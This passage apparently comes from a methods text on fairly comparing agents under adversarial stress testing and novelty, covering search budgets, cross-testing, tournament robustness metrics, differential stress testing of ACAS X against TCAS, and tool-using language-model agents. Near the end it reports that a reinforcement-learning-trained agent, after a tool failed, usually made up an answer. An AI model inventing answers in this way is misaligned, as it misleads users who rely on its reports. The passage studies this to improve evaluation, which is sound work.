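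The size of this bias depends on how many weaknesses the agents share. Betten and colleagues measured this overlap on small versions of four Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies per game with the same algorithm, searched for situations in which one policy failed within ten steps, and ran 20 other strong policies from the same situations. In Space Invaders, about 88% of the other policies also failed, on average. In Breakout, only about 25% did, so a ranking based on those situations would have been very unfair to the policy used to find them.

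Some of the overlap in Space Invaders may come from impossible tests, which every policy fails. Betten and colleagues could confirm that only 38% to 49% of the cases there were solvable, depending on how they generated them.

Agents may also share failures because some settings make a task hard for almost any policy. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* found clusters of failures in the settings that the researchers had expected to be hard, and these clusters appeared in agents trained with different algorithms. Other failures were scattered and did not follow this pattern. They are more likely to be specific to one agent, so they are a poor basis for ranking others.

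The same problem arises in evaluating language models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took standard language tests and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model, repeating this with 18 adversaries. Every model's score tended to fall, but scores fell further for models built on the same pretrained network as the adversary, and the ranking changed with the choice of adversary. On one test, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and all scored between about 35% and 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, so a few questions could change a model's rank.

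The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers human annotators disagreed on. Without a validity check, a search for an agent's failures also tends to collect faulty tests.

### Making the comparison fair

*Equal search budgets.* Each agent should get the same set of allowed changes, the same limit on their size, the same search method, and the same number of episodes, restarts and retests. Episodes are a better measure of the budget than hours if the agents run at different speeds. If one agent runs ten times as fast as the other, the tester can run ten times as many episodes with it in an hour, and is more likely to find its rare failures.

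The search method also has to suit both agents. If only one has a training log, a search that learns from the log will probably find more of that agent's failures. A search that needs no log is fairer, even though it is weaker.

*Cross-testing.* After searching for each agent's worst cases, the tester runs every agent on all of them. The success rates here are illustrative again:

| Conditions found by attacking | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
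|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 75% | 60% |
| Agent B | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| Agent C | 65% | 40% | 35% |

Agent A scores 20% on its own worst cases, the lowest of the three agents, but it does better than B or C on the conditions found by attacking those two. It therefore probably has one severe weakness and is otherwise robust. The conditions found by attacking C are the fairest test of A against B, because the tester chose them without using either agent. A scores 65% on them and B scores 40%.

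Cross-testing can also reveal a weak search. C succeeds 25% of the time in the conditions found by attacking B, but 35% of the time in those found by attacking C itself. The search on C therefore missed conditions that are harder for C, and the tester should lower the estimate of C's worst-case success rate.

The tester can choose hard conditions using several agents that are not being compared. Betten and colleagues ranked their policies by score and assigned them alternately to a selection group and an evaluation group, to make the groups about equally strong. They started with failures that a fuzzer had found by attacking one policy, and kept those that many of the 15 policies in the selection group failed and at least one passed. The evaluation group failed these tests more often than tests chosen with a single policy, by 5 to 17 percentage points depending on the game.

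Held-out novelties, as in SAIL-ON, are changes written by people who have never seen the agents, so they don't deliberately favour any of them. Developers must submit their final agents before seeing the changes. Once developers have seen the results, they can train the next version on the same changes, and comparing that version with an older agent is no longer fair.

An agent that can adapt during a test may have an advantage over one that cannot, even when both face the same change. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) compares several kinds of agent that attack a simulated computer network after its addresses change. Only some of the agents could adapt during the test, and their computing budgets also differed, so the researchers warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of algorithms. The agents also failed for different reasons,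 which their scores alone would not have shown. Some conventional learners never got past scanning the network, while some agents based on language models followed a sensible plan but got stuck in loops or issued invalid commands.

### A tournament before and after each change

When agents play against each other, a change to the rules affects every player. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) studied this with 30 strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma under 20 payoff changes, and ten strategies for two-player Texas Hold'em poker under five rule changes.

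They ran a tournament in which every strategy met every other, first under the original rules and then under each change. They recorded the results in an *agent matrix*, a table M in which the cell M(i, m) is agent i's score against agent m. The score could be the share of games won or, in poker, the share of the money held at the end. The two players' scores always add up to 1:

M(i, m) + M(m, i) = 1

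From the matrix M′ after a change, they calculate two measures. *Per-agent robustness* is agent i's average score against its n − 1 opponents:

robustness(i) = [sum of M′(i, m) over all opponents m] / (n − 1)

An agent gets one such number for each change, so the 30 Prisoner's Dilemma strategies have 20 numbers each. *Global impact* is the average size of the shift across all the cells, leaving out the diagonal:

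global impact = [sum of |M′(i, m) − M(i, m)| over all i ≠ m] / [n(n − 1)]

### A three-agent example

Suppose A scores 0.7 against B and 0.6 against C, and B and C score 0.5 against each other. After a change, A scores 0.4 against B and 0.5 against C, and B and C still score 0.5 against each other.

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.65 → 0.45 |
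| B | 0.3 → 0.6 | – | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| C | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | – | 0.45 → 0.50 |

The six cells shift by 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0, so the global impact is 0.8 / 6 = 0.133. The robustness scores, which are the averages after the change, are 0.45 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C.

Kejriwal and colleagues describe robustness in their introduction as the average change in an agent's results, but the robustness formula measures only the results after the change, without subtracting the earlier score. An agent that falls from 0.90 to 0.60 therefore gets a higher robustness score than one that stays at 0.55. Kejriwal and colleagues do suggest comparing the scores with the agent's earlier performance, which a tester should always do.

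Global impact does not show whether scores rose or fell. If A's scores had risen by the same amounts, to 1.0 against B and 0.7 against C, the global impact would still be 0.133, although A would have gained from the change.

Removing the absolute value signs would not help, because every point that one agent loses goes to another. In the example, A's average falls by 0.20, B's rises by 0.15 and C's rises by 0.05, which add up to zero. The average across all the agents is always 0.5. In a zero-sum tournament, negative impact therefore makes sense only for one named agent:

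negative impact on i = average of M(i, m) − average of M′(i, m)

This is 0.20 for A, but even this number depends on which other agents are in the tournament. If a second copy of C joined, A's average would fall from 0.63 to 0.47, a negative impact of 0.17. A's loss might also come from B handling the new rules well rather than A handling them badly.

Luck also inflates global impact, because the measure uses absolute values, so random increases and decreases don't cancel out. If two equally good agents play 100 independent games under the original rules and then another 100 under the same rules, each agent's win ratio will differ between the two sets by about 0.056 on average. Researchers can account for this by running the original tournament twice and reporting the global impact between the two runs.

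### Twenty payoff changes, but only three main effects

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the original version of the study, both get 6 points (R) if they cooperate and 1 point (P) if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 points (T) and the cooperator gets 0 (S). Each pair of strategies played 100 rounds.

Robustness scores varied most for Cooperator, which always cooperates, and Defector, which always defects, ranging from about 0.35 to 0.65. They varied very little for Tit-for-Tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Kejriwal and colleagues also tested whether each strategy's average over the 20 changes differed from its original score. The difference was significant at the 99% level for 27 of the 30 strategies and at the 95% level for one more. The two exceptions were Appeaser, which switches its move whenever the opponent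 defects, and an adaptive version of Tit-for-Tat.

A little algebra accounts for most of this. When both players make the same choice, they get the same payoff, so R and P can't put either one ahead. Let d₁ be the number of rounds in which only player 1 defects, and d₂ the number in which only player 2 does. Then

player 1's points − player 2's points = (T − S) × (d₁ − d₂)

As long as the players make the same moves as before, whoever was ahead stays ahead if T is greater than S, falls behind if S is greater than T, and draws if they are equal. The reported impacts follow this pattern:

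| Payoffs when only one player defects | Payoff changes | Reported global impact |
|---|---|---|
| Defector gets more, as in the original | 1–4, 13, 16, 19 | Minimal for 1, 2 and 3 |
| Both get the same | 9–12, 17, 18 | Moderate for 10, 11, 17 and 18 |
| Cooperator gets more | 5–8, 14, 15, 20 | High for all seven |

Although the payoffs changed in 20 ways, the tournament mostly produced three outcomes: the same order, a draw, or the reverse order. A tester who wants 20 different tests should check that they differ in their effects on the score as well as in their payoff numbers.

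The algebra also explains Tit-for-Tat's narrow spread. Tit-for-Tat defects alone only after its opponent has defected alone, so their counts of lone defections never differ by more than one. It therefore finishes almost level with every opponent, whichever payoff is larger. This stability does not show that Tit-for-Tat earns many points under the new payoffs.

The 27 significant results are little evidence that the effects are large, because a strategy can pass the test with a very small effect. Suppose a strategy's original score is m, and it scores m under the seven changes that preserve the order, 0.5 under the six that force a draw, and 1 − m under the seven that reverse the order. Its average over the 20 changes is 0.5. The test statistic is then 5.2 for every value of m except 0.5, and a value of 2.9 is significant at the 99% level. A strategy whose scores range from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore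 gets the same statistic as one whose scores range from 0.35 to 0.65. Real scores won't follow this pattern exactly, but the example shows why a tester should report the size of each effect.

The scores can also hide large changes in points, because the Prisoner's Dilemma is not naturally zero-sum. Payoff change 4 cuts the reward for mutual cooperation from 6 to 1, so two players who always cooperate fall from 600 points each to 100, but the matrix shows 0.5 for both players before and after the change. Under change 9, players get 60 points each if they make the same choice and 20,000 each if they make different ones. Strategy still greatly affects how many points each player gets, but it doesn't affect who wins. Every agent scores 0.5, which is why Kejriwal and colleagues write that strategy no longer matters under this change.

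Most of these strategies follow a short rule, such as "defect forever once the opponent has defected". Three are Q-learners, which learn from their payoffs as they play, although the study describes all its agents as fixed. None was trained beforehand and then frozen, so the results are only indirect evidence about trained agents. The study is more useful as an example of how to set up and analyse a tournament.

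### Why the random poker player came first

The poker agents also followed simple rules, such as calling every bet or raising only with strong cards. Each pair played 1,000 hands in the original game and under each of five changes: the players swapped hands before the showdown, the ranking of hand types was shuffled, the ranking of card values was shuffled, the deck held only tens and above, or the players had fewer actions available.

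Exchanging hands had the largest global impact, about 0.09. The next largest, about 0.07, came from allowing players only to fold or bet everything after the first three shared cards. The other three changes had less effect. The study does not report rerunning the original tournament, so it is hard to tell how much of these smaller effects is luck.

A player that chose its actions at random had the highest average robustness. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that rule changes disrupt it little because its strategy has no pattern. That may be part of the reason, but the random player was also doing well before any change. Against one of the two most elaborate agents, it had ended up with 76% of the money. The random player sometimes bets everything, and six of the ten strategies always fold to such a bet after the first three shared cards, so it probably won many pots without good cards. Since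 the robustness formula doesn't subtract the original score, a strategy that exploits weak opponents under every version of the rules gets a high robustness score. To find out whether the random player is less sensitive to change, a tester would subtract its original average and add stronger opponents.

### Searching for cases where only one system fails

When a developer wants to replace an old system with a new one, the most useful cases are those where the new system fails and the old one does not. *Differential stress testing* searches for these cases directly. Lee and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing, their search for the most likely failure, to run two simulators side by side, one with the new system and one with the old. At each step, the adversary gives both simulators the same random seed, so they produce the same disturbances until the two systems start to behave differently.

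For the system under test, the adversary earns the same reward as in ordinary adaptive stress testing. For the baseline, the signs are reversed, so the adversary loses the failure bonus R_E if the baseline fails and gains the baseline's miss distance if it does not. The total also includes the log probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators. The adversary therefore gains most from a likely sequence of events in which the system under test fails while the baseline stays far from failure.

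A tester could instead find failures of the new system and replay them on the old one. This is simpler, but the search ignores the old system, so it may use its whole budget on situations that neither system can handle.

Lee and colleagues compared a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters for near mid-air collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in such a near collision. They then searched for the reverse and found 39 near collisions that happened with TCAS but not with ACAS X.

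These counts are only weak evidence in favour of ACAS X. The 28 paths came from ten encounters and the 39 from 22, and paths from the same encounter are not independent. If the two systems were equally easy to defeat, chance would produce a gap as large as ten encounters against 22 about one time in 20. Ordinary simulations, the largest with 75 million encounters, provide better evidence on overall safety. In them, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

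The differential search was more useful for explaining how ACAS X, the new system, could be worse than TCAS. ACAS X waits longer before it warns pilots, which avoids many unnecessary alerts. In some of the near collisions, an aircraft was climbing or descending so fast that the pilot could not respond in time. TCAS had warned the pilots earlier in these cases and kept the aircraft apart. In the opposite search, for cases where TCAS did worse, TCAS sometimes issued an instruction to cross in altitude and reversed it just before the aircraft crossed. Lee and colleagues judged all the ACAS X cases to be very rare in practice, so a designer might reasonably accept them in return for fewer alerts.

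A tester who has no older system to compare against can train a second agent. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) fuzz an agent for two hours, record everything it does, and train a "challenger" on the recording. They search for starting states from which the challenger earns more reward than the original agent. In an environment without randomness, the difference in reward is a lower limit on the original agent's regret from that state.

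Across five control tasks, two-hour searches found an average of 2,518 such cases per task. Any gap above zero counts, and two equally good agents will each do better from some starting states. In CartPole, the agent and the challengers performed almost equally, averaging 495.7 and 496.0 steps, yet each search found about 106 cases. To decide which is better overall, a tester also has to count the cases in which the original agent wins. A challenger's average score does not show how useful it is for finding weaknesses. Another training method produced challengers that averaged 499.8 steps but found only 84 cases.

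He and colleagues varied only the starting state. A challenger trained on episodes under the original rules may be as unprepared for a new rule as the agent it is supposed to check.

### Difficulty depends on the agent

Agents would be easier to compare if each novelty had a difficulty rating, because a tester could then give each agent different novelties with the same rating. After three major evaluations, SAIL-ON had not found a way to produce such ratings. Holder and colleagues report that no clear set of variables determines a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities.

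The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a single number can't describe how hard a change is for every agent. Under payoff change 20, a lone cooperator gets 15,200 points and a lone defector gets 1,110. This raises the tournament scores of strategies that usually cooperate and lowers those of strategies that usually defect, so the change is easy for Cooperator and hard for Defector.

Agents with different training share clusters of failures, which suggests that difficulty does not depend entirely on the individual agent. Agents with the same sensors, actions and training task will probably find many of the same conditions hard. Holder and colleagues still think it is worth looking for features of a novelty that make adaptation harder in general.

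For now, a tester can measure difficulty only by running agents. Betten and colleagues' difficulty score, the share of policies in a panel that fail a solvable test, is a sensible choice if the report names the panel, because a test that 80% of one panel fails may be easy for an agent with a different design. If one agent loses 20 points on one set of "hard" novelties and another loses 30 on a different set, the agents can't be safely compared, since the gap may come from the novelties.

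### Agents that use changing software tools

The same method works for agents built on language models, where the environment consists of users' requests and software tools. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues trained two agents from the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One learned by imitating correct examples (supervised fine-tuning) and the other by reinforcement learning. Both learned to answer questions about places by calling tools that look up coordinates, telephone numbers and prices. The researchers gave the agents similar amounts of computation, then changed the requests, the tools or the tools' replies and tested both agents on the same 880 questions.

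The ranking depended on the change. This table gives the accuracy of each agent at the end of training:

| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| New keyword for passing inputs to a tool | 82% | 92% |
| Vaguer or more colloquial request | 78% | 75% |
| Irrelevant detail added to the request | 75% | 61% |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning started nine percentage points ahead of the supervised agent but ended 14 behind when requests contained irrelevant detail. It coped better with most changes to the tools. In one test, a tool kept its name, but its new description said not to use it for its old purpose. The supervised agent often used it that way anyway, and its accuracy fell by 50 points. The reinforcement learning agent was more likely to follow the new description.

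Both agents did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which the tools depended on one another. The instructions explained the new order, but the agents often acted as if the old one still applied. Lv and colleagues conclude that both had memorised a sequence of steps.

In another test, a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed. This test is fair because the agent can succeed by saying that it can't answer, whereas a validity check would throw out an impossible CartPole task. The supervised agent declined to answer in only 0.2% of cases. The agent trained by reinforcement learning also rarely declined. It usually acknowledged that the tool had failed, then made up an answer. Its training had rewarded correct answers and contained no unsolvable questions, so it had never received a reward for declining.

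Lv and colleagues then retrained the supervised agent with altered examples in the training data, which raised its refusal rate to 99.6%. The new examples did not include the test's own variations, but they did include the same kind of problem, fatal errors with no alternative tool. Comparing the retrained agent with the other two therefore shows the benefit of training for the problem. A fair test of how all three handle novelty would need a kind of change that none of them had seen.
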